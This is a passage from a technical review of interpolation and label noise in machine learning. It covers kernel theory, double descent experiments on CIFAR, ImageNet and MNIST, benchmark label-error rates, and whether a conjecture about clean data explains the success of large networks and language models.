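An ordinary kernel has nearly this form when the inputs have many dimensions. Take a Gaussian kernel on a sphere, K = exp(−η(1 − cos θ)), where θ is the angle between two inputs and a larger η means a narrower kernel. In high dimensions, two random inputs are almost orthogonal, so cos θ is close to zero and K is close to e^(−η)(1 + η cos θ), a constant plus a linear kernel. For an input paired with itself, K is 1, which is larger than the linear formula gives. The surplus appears only on the diagonal of the similarity matrix and acts as a ridge penalty. Relative to the linear part, its size is

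b = (e^η − 1 − η)/η.

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) works out the consequences for classification when n and d grow in proportion. The true class is the sign of a linear function of the input, and a fraction ε of the labels is random, so the flip rate is ρ = ε/2. The next table gives the clean error at ρ = 10%, calculated from this theory and not taken from published experiments.

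| Classifier | n/d = 1 | n/d = 4 | n/d = 10 | n/d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the raw inputs | 50% | 19.4% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| Gaussian kernel, η = 0.1 (wide) | 35.4% | 19.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| Gaussian kernel, η = 1.59 | 30.9% | 18.6% | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| Gaussian kernel, η = 5 (narrow) | 31.7% | 20.4% | 13.5% | 3.9% |

All three kernels fit every wrong label at every sample size. Least squares on the raw inputs stops fitting them all once n exceeds d, but this gives it no real advantage. For large n/d, the error is about 0.38/√(n/d) in every row, and Farné and colleagues proved that for squared loss neither the kernel nor the penalty changes this leading term. The error of the best possible classifier falls faster, in proportion to d/n.

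The best kernel for interpolation has

b = π/(2(1 − 2ρ)²) − 1,

which is 0.57 with clean labels, 1.45 at ρ = 10% and 3.36 at ρ = 20%. This is the noise-to-signal ratio of the labels, so it agrees with the rule of Canatar and colleagues. For a Gaussian kernel, it means η of about 0.84, 1.59 and 2.46, so noisier labels call for a narrower kernel. At the best b, an interpolating kernel matches the lowest error that any kernel in this family reaches with a tuned ridge penalty.

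Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, tracked the error throughout training and found that early stopping helps only if b is below this best value. For one kernel with b of about 1.9, training until every label fits is the best choice at flip rates up to 13%. At higher rates, stopping early helps, but the gains marked in their plot are only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. Early stopping matters much more for the linear models, which have no built-in penalty, when they are near their threshold.

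These results help explain why Belkin and colleagues found near-optimal accuracy with interpolating Gaussian kernels on noisy labels, even though the Gaussian kernel is catastrophic in theory. Their artificial data had 50 dimensions, and MNIST images have 784 pixels. In 50 dimensions, k^(2/d) rises only from 1 to 1.45 as k goes from 1 to 10,000, so the eigenvalues hardly fall and leave a large built-in penalty. In five dimensions, the same quantity reaches 40. Getting past the fourth group of eigenfunctions in 50 dimensions would take over 250,000 examples, and the penalty from later groups would remain. The catastrophic limit is correct, but data with this many dimensions probably never reach it. This is less certain for images, because they vary mostly in far fewer directions than they have pixels.

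A test on photographs partly supports the theory. Farné and colleagues trained Gaussian kernels to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using about 12,300 training images, a fifth of which were automobiles with random labels. The best kernel was narrower with almost no explicit penalty than with a tuned penalty (η of about 6.75 against 4.0), as expected if the narrower kernel makes up for the missing penalty. But the error at the tuned penalty also depended on the width, which the theory for squared loss does not predict for wide kernels. The task is also easier than one with flipped labels, because only the automobiles had random labels, and the classifier could fit many of them without affecting its scores for cats and dogs.

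### When a kernel SVM is the same as kernel interpolation

Most of this theory concerns classifiers that fit the labels exactly, while a hard-margin SVM requires only yf(x) ≥ 1. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (Kaushik, McRae and colleagues, 2023) explains that the two give the same classifier when every coefficient in K⁻¹y has the same sign as its label. This condition is equivalent to the earlier leave-one-out test, which requires yf(x) < 1 for each left-out example.

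Earlier guarantees required independent features, which kernels rarely have. Kaushik and colleagues proved the match for kernels with bounded but dependent eigenfunctions, such as waves of different frequencies, when labels are random given the input. In their argument, the interpolating function is close to a shrunken copy of the average label at each input. If the shrinkage is strong enough and the fitted noise small enough, no left-out score reaches 1. Label flips should help, because they already reduce the magnitude of the average label to at most 1 − 2ρ.

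Whether the SVM and the exact fit coincide depends strongly on the width of the kernel. In the high-dimensional model with n/d = 4 and ρ = 10%, the left-out scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1 for the narrow Gaussian kernel with η = 5. A score of 1 is ten standard deviations away, so the two classifiers coincide for any realistic dataset. At η = 1.59, the standard deviation is 0.53 and about 5% of the examples fail the test, so the classifiers differ.

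Farné and colleagues found that interpolating SVMs and exact fits had almost the same lowest error, even where the two methods differ. A tuned penalty gives the SVM a small advantage. At ρ = 5% and n/d = 2.2, an SVM with a ReLU kernel reached a clean error of 20.3%, compared with 20.8% for the best squared-loss kernel and 20.1% for the best possible classifier. No SVM that fitted all the wrong labels did as well as the best tuned one.

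## Do large, clean datasets explain the good results of very large neural networks?

Clean labels probably explain part of these results. In experiments with neural networks, fitting the training data perfectly does more harm when some labels are wrong, and a larger dataset does not remove the harm if its labels are just as noisy. But many successful networks, including most language models, never fit their training data perfectly, so this explanation does not apply to them.

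### The conjecture

Lee and Cherkassky found that small models beat large ones on noisy digits, while most published results for neural networks show the opposite. They suspect that "large and 'clean' data sets" explain the good results of the second descent. At the end of their paper, they add that the second descent should do better when the sample is large and the classes are separable, meaning that the Bayes error is small ("say, under 5%"). They leave open exactly when a small model does better than an interpolating one.

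If the true classes do not overlap, the Bayes error on noisy labels equals the flip rate ρ, so the condition allows up to about 5% wrong labels. Even a correctly labelled dataset can fail the condition if its examples are ambiguous.

Lee and Cherkassky have some evidence that their account extends from linear classifiers to networks, but it comes from clean data. They trained both layers of a network with one hidden layer on the same 800 digits for 6,000 epochs (passes through the data). With 2,000 hidden units, the squared norm of the output weights was 2.3, for which their formula gives a bound of 5.9%, and the test error was 3.1%. Least squares on 2,000 random features had a squared norm of 3.3 and a test error of 3.7%. The similar norms and test errors support their idea that a very wide network acts much like a linear classifier on its last hidden layer.

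### Why more data is not enough

The argument for large datasets is that the bound for models with no training mistakes, (3h/n)(ln(n/h) + 1), should be small when the number of examples n is large. The bound depends only on the ratio of the VC dimension h to n, so it shrinks as n grows only if h grows more slowly than n, and noisy labels prevent this.

No classifier has an expected noisy test error below ρ, so a valid bound on that error cannot fall below ρ. At ρ = 10%, the formula gives 10% when h is about 0.0053n. If the bound is valid, h must therefore exceed this level for every interpolating model, however much data there is. The next table gives the smallest h for several error floors. These values omit the term for the probability that the bound fails, because that term has little effect when n is large.

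| Lowest possible error | Smallest h/n | h for 800 examples | h for 50,000 | h for 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0004 | 0.3 | 19 | 450 |
| 5% | 0.0024 | 1.9 | 118 | 2,840 |
| 10% | 0.0053 | 4.3 | 267 | 6,420 |
| 20% | 0.0124 | 9.9 | 618 | 14,800 |

With clean labels and separable classes, there is no such floor. If the squared norm stayed at 3.3, the bound would fall from 8.0% with 800 digits to 1.1% with 8,000 and 0.14% with 80,000. But the norm would probably rise somewhat, because a larger sample contains more 5s that look like 8s.

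So the two parts of the conjecture are linked. More data can bring the bound close to zero only if the labels are clean and the classes barely overlap. At a Bayes error of 5%, the bound stays at or above 5% for any n.

A noisy error of ρ means a clean error of zero, but nothing makes the bound fall all the way to its floor at ρ. With h/n = 0.01 and ρ = 10%, the bound is 16.8%, which guarantees only that the clean error is below 8.5%. A real network might still do much better than the bound can prove as its dataset grows, but one has to train networks to find out.

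Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a large image-recognition network, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 until it fitted every label. They used between 5,000 and 40,000 images and label-flip rates from 0 to 50%. More flips led to a higher clean test error, and as they added images, this extra error settled at a level above zero.

They also tried almost the easiest task possible, in which the inputs were points on a sphere in ten dimensions and the true label was always the same. Even slight label noise kept an interpolating three-layer network from learning to predict that label everywhere.

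Two copies of one network were trained on a two-class version of MNIST, with up to 60,000 images and some labels flipped. The copy trained for a single epoch approached zero clean error as the dataset grew, despite the flipped labels, but the copy trained until it fitted every label did not. Large noisy datasets can therefore be very useful, but mainly for networks whose training stops before they fit the noise.

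This evidence is incomplete because the Wide ResNet stayed the same size while its dataset grew eightfold, which cut the number of parameters per image by a factor of eight. In the linear theory, interpolation does less harm when there are more features per example, so a network that grew with the data might have performed better. Mallinar and colleagues also describe their datasets as at most moderate in size.

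### Peaks with and without added noise

Preetum Nakkiran and several co-authors published the best-known curves of test error at different levels of label noise in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, at many widths. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the test error levelled off near the interpolation threshold. As they corrupted more of the labels, up to 20%, this plateau became a peak. On CIFAR-100, a similar photograph dataset with 100 classes, the error peaked even with the original labels. They treated label noise as one way to make a task harder for the model, not as a requirement for double descent.

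Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, give noise a more central role. They replaced the labels of 10% or 20% of the training images with random ones from all ten classes, which corresponds to ρ = 9% or 18%. The first experiment used 4,000 MNIST digits and networks with one hidden layer of up to 1,000 units. Without added noise, the test error fell steadily as the networks grew, even past the threshold at about 15 units. With added noise, it had a clear peak.

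The second experiment used all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and five-layer convolutional networks. This time a peak appeared even without added noise, and adding more noise made it higher and moved it towards larger networks. Gu and colleagues suspect that the peak without added noise comes from labels that were already wrong in CIFAR-10.

In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) trained similar convolutional networks for 4,000 epochs and found double descent on CIFAR-100 with its original labels. They link the double descent to the complexity of the dataset, which has few examples per class.

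To test the effect of label quality more directly, they also corrupted 80% of the training labels in 20 randomly chosen classes of CIFAR-100 and left the other 80 classes alone. As the networks grew, the error on test images from the untouched classes still peaked and fell again, but this pattern disappeared for the corrupted classes. The networks and the dataset size were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the labels.

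This supports the conjecture's claim about cleanliness, though at a very high noise level. If most of the mislabeled examples in a class had the same wrong label, that label would outnumber the correct one, and no method could recover the truth from those labels alone. Testing 10% or 20% corruption in the chosen classes would be more informative about ordinary datasets.

### How many benchmark labels are wrong?

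Gu and colleagues attribute the peak on CIFAR-10 to existing label errors, while Gamba and colleagues take the peak on CIFAR-100 as a sign that artificial noise is not needed to produce one. Both interpretations depend on how clean the original datasets are.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), by Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller, estimated that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average across ten widely used datasets. An algorithm used trained models' predictions to flag labels that were probably wrong, and paid reviewers checked the flagged examples.

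| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Wrong test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | about 6,000 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,200 | 5.83% |

These rates are lower limits, because nobody reviewed the examples that the algorithm did not flag. They also describe the test sets, and the rates in the training sets may differ somewhat.

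CIFAR-100 is not a clean dataset by this measure. Its label errors alone exceed the 5% limit slightly, even without counting ambiguous pictures. A peak on CIFAR-100 therefore does not show that clean data can produce a peak.

Gu and colleagues' explanation for CIFAR-10 is less convincing. If the training labels are roughly as accurate as the test labels, about 270 of the 50,000 are wrong. Correctly labelled images can have the same effect as wrong labels if a network near its threshold can fit them only by memorising them. Least squares similarly had a peak when the labels were clean but no linear score could match them. The hard images in CIFAR-10 probably contribute more to the peak than its few wrong labels do.

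Random flips are also a poor imitation of real mistakes. Google's *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (2020) warns that studies of randomly assigned labels may produce findings that differ from practical experience or even contradict it. People who label photographs tend to confuse similar classes, or to name one object when the picture shows several. Such errors are harder to detect than random ones but may do less damage, since the wrong label is often nearly right. Nearly all the noise in the experiments described here is random, so the flip rates at which it does harm may not carry over to real datasets.

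### Fitting every label in ImageNet

ImageNet is the natural test case for the conjecture because it is large but not especially clean. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) compared it with CIFAR-10 in *Realistic Deep Learning May Not Fit Benignly*. They call overfitting benign if performance on held-out images does not drop as the network fits more of its training set, which is easier to check than the usual definition.

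A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs fitted all of its labels and passed this test. Overfitting did harm a deeper ResNet trained on ImageNet well beyond the usual 90 epochs. Its test loss rose as it fitted more of the 1.2 million training images, 24 times as many as CIFAR-10 has.

Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to label noise combined with too few parameters. They estimate that the ResNet has roughly ten million parameters and ImageNet roughly a million images, and they prove that, for linear classifiers, wrong labels do lasting harm when the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion. To test this explanation, they flipped between 10% and 60% of the labels in CIFAR-10. In the runs they describe in detail, which had up to 40% of labels flipped, accuracy on held-out images rose, then fluctuated, and finally fell as the network began to fit the wrong labels, with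 a steeper fall when there was more noise. At a noise level of ρ = 20%, they also varied the width of a Wide ResNet by a factor of four and found that extra width reduced the harm.

They then tried to prevent the harm through self-training, which here meant leaving out examples with suspicious labels. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels flipped, they trained normally until epoch 132, then dropped every training image whose given label differed from the network's prediction. On ImageNet, they started at epoch 89 and dropped images whose label was not among the network's top five predictions. With ordinary training, accuracy on held-out images fell in both cases. With the filter, it kept improving and ended higher than the accuracy of a network stopped early.

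For CIFAR-10, this is good evidence that wrong labels cause the fall, because Wen and colleagues added those labels themselves. The evidence is weaker for ImageNet, because the filter removes any image that is hard for the network, whether its label is wrong or the picture is merely unusual. The experiment shows that fitting the hardest images does harm, but not how many of them have wrong labels.

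The two datasets also differ in other ways. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes, and many of its pictures show several objects. ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, which is about 220 per training image for CIFAR-10 but only about ten for ImageNet. Label quality, the number of classes and the relative size of the network would all shift the results in the same direction, so comparing the two datasets cannot separate their effects. Training a much wider network on ImageNet until it fits every label, or relabelling the training set by hand, would help separate them.

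### A task with an exact rule

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) make the best case for large models on noisy data. They trained networks to add two numbers modulo 113. The inputs a and b run from 0 to 112, and the correct answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. Liu and Lu trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs and replaced a share ρ of the training answers with wrong numbers chosen at random. The networks had one hidden layer with between 17 and 4,097 units, and most runs lasted 200,000 epochs.

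The test error showed double descent across noise levels, optimisers and activation functions (the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies). Past the interpolation threshold, larger networks did at least as well as smaller ones. Accuracy stopped improving at some size for two of the activation functions, but generally kept rising for ReLU, the function used for the random features in the digit experiment.

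None of this contradicts the conjecture. Lee and Cherkassky also saw the error on noisy digits fall as models grew past the threshold, but it stayed above the best small model's error. Liu and Lu report that larger models have lower error within the second descent, which is a weaker claim than saying the second descent reaches a lower error than the first.

The task is also unusually favourable. It has an exact rule, so all the uncertainty comes from the noise that Liu and Lu added. It also has 113 possible answers, so random errors are divided among 112 wrong ones. When 80% of the labels are wrong, the correct answer still appears 20% of the time, while each wrong answer appears 0.7% of the time. With two classes, flips reduce the average label to 1 − 2ρ of its original strength. With K classes and evenly spread errors, the factor is 1 − ρK/(K − 1). At ρ = 80% and K = 113 this is 0.19, the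 same as for two classes at ρ = 40%. By the same measure, 20% wrong labels in a ten-class dataset correspond to only 11% in a two-class one.

On clean data, networks solve this task with weights that form waves, rising and falling regularly in each hidden unit as a, b or the answer increases. At 80% noise the networks' answers were poor, but test accuracy became near-perfect when Liu and Lu split the weights into waves of different frequencies and kept only the strongest frequency in each unit. The discarded frequencies contained most of the network's memory of the wrong answers.

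So the network contained the rule, but the fitted noise hid it in the output. Recovering it required knowing in advance that the solution consists of waves. When Liu and Lu instead tried to keep only the units responsible for the rule, accuracy improved much less, which suggests that the rule and the memorised errors share the same units. No comparable filter is available for photographs or text.

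### Networks that do not interpolate

The conjecture concerns the second descent, where the training error is zero. Wen and colleagues point out that the best networks often do not reach zero training error, even when they have more parameters than training examples. On ImageNet, the usual training schedule ends before the network has fitted all of the labels, and further training made the results worse. Since these networks did not interpolate the training data, harmless interpolation cannot explain their good results.

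Language models are even further from meeting the conjecture's conditions. They learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, so each token in the training text is the label for the text before it. After "She opened the", the next word could be "door", "letter" or "window", and even a perfect model would often guess wrong. The Bayes error is therefore far above 5%, which means that no large collection of ordinary text is clean in Lee and Cherkassky's sense, even after careful editing.

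Wen and colleagues nevertheless tried to fit a small language model to the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. The model was a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. One of the two runs lasted 4,800 epochs. The model overfitted heavily, as they had expected, given the uncertainty of the next word.

Developers of large language models mostly avoid this by making only one or a few passes through an enormous amount of text. In 2022, for instance, DeepMind trained its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. Each token serves as a label, so the model had 20 labels per parameter. Large models do memorise some passages, especially those that occur often, but their average training error stays well above zero.

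Neither the premise nor the condition of the conjecture, then, holds for pretraining. Lee and Cherkassky's claim is about interpolating models, so the success of language models does not refute it, but their explanation cannot account for that success either. A closer parallel is the network that Mallinar and colleagues trained on each noisy digit only once. It did not fit the individual errors, and it improved steadily with more data.

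Fine-tuning a language model for a narrower task may be different, because it often uses far fewer examples and makes several passes over them, which brings the model closer to interpolation. Label quality could then matter in the way the conjecture describes, but none of these experiments tests this.

### Learned features, inductive bias and regularisation

Besides clean data, properties of the networks themselves could explain the good results. One possibility is that a network learns useful features that survive the noise. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) examined this in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, using 4,000 MNIST digits and CIFAR-10. For each setting, they trained ten networks that differed only in their starting weights. They then found each test image's nearest neighbour in one network's hidden layer and checked how close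 the same two images were in another network's hidden layer.

The hidden layers of large networks agreed almost perfectly with one another at every noise level. Hidden layers trained on moderately noisy labels also agreed with those trained on the original labels. But with noisy labels, even large networks trained on identical data disagreed in their final scores for the ten classes, and the disagreement grew with the noise. Umar and colleagues conclude that in large networks most of the damage occurs in the last layer.

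If they are right, the results for linear classifiers are more relevant to neural networks than one might expect, because the last layer is a linear classifier that has to fit the wrong labels using features the noise has hardly affected. Refitting only this layer on a small set of clean labels should then restore much of the lost accuracy. However, the features do depend somewhat on the labels. Networks trained on completely random labels ended up with hidden layers less informative than random features.

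Gu and colleagues propose a related idea, that large networks isolate the wrong labels. For each mislabelled training image, they looked at its nearest correctly labelled neighbours in the last hidden layer and checked whether most of them belonged to the image's true class. On MNIST, this was true of around 70% of the mislabelled images in networks below the threshold, and of nearly all of them in the largest networks. In the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the share was only about 60%. In ResNet18, it fell to zero at the threshold and stayed there, so a cat mislabelled as a dog had mostly dogs as neighbours.

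The ResNet18 result contradicts the idea of isolation, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. Gamba and colleagues found something similar with another method. When they slightly altered the training images, large networks kept predicting the wrong label over a wide region around each mislabelled image. In the usual account of benign overfitting, a wrong label affects predictions only in a very small region around the mislabelled image.

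These findings may be compatible with those of Umar and colleagues, who compared test images rather than mislabelled training images. A network could move the images it has memorised into the wrong class and still treat most new images normally. But Umar and colleagues did not test a ResNet, so it is not yet known whether a ResNet's features are equally robust.

Inductive bias, a method's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, is harder to rule out as an explanation. Gu and colleagues trained ResNets and plainer convolutional networks on the same images with the same noise. The ResNets were initially better at intermediate sizes. With added label noise, the largest plain networks scored about 5 percentage points higher in test accuracy than the largest ResNets. Dataset size and cleanliness cannot explain this gap, since they were the same for both.

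Lee and Cherkassky partly allow for such effects by including some inductive bias in their explanation: small starting weights, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and similar methods keep a large network's weights small during training. They do not offer a way to calculate how these choices affect h in a deep network, and they say that it may be impossible. Their theory therefore cannot predict which of two architectures will handle wrong labels better.

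Regularisation can also determine whether a network reaches the second descent. In the arithmetic experiments, stronger weight decay moved the interpolation threshold to larger networks, so a network that fitted all of the wrong answers under weaker decay could leave some unfitted under stronger decay. Liu and Lu note that this can be an advantage when the labels are noisy. The optimiser also mattered. With plain gradient descent, only one of the settings they tried led to noticeable learning of the rule, and its accuracy was still low after 200,000 epochs.

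Early stopping works best if a network learns the correct labels before the wrong ones. Wen and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern, as do those of Gamba and colleagues, whose small networks fitted mostly correct labels. Liu and Lu found the reverse at the very start of training, when their networks memorised the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones. They saw the same order on MNIST. In both cases they computed each update from the whole training set, and they suggest that wrong labels affect the weights more strongly under these conditions. Large networks usually learn from small batches instead, so early stopping is probably still a reasonable protection for them.
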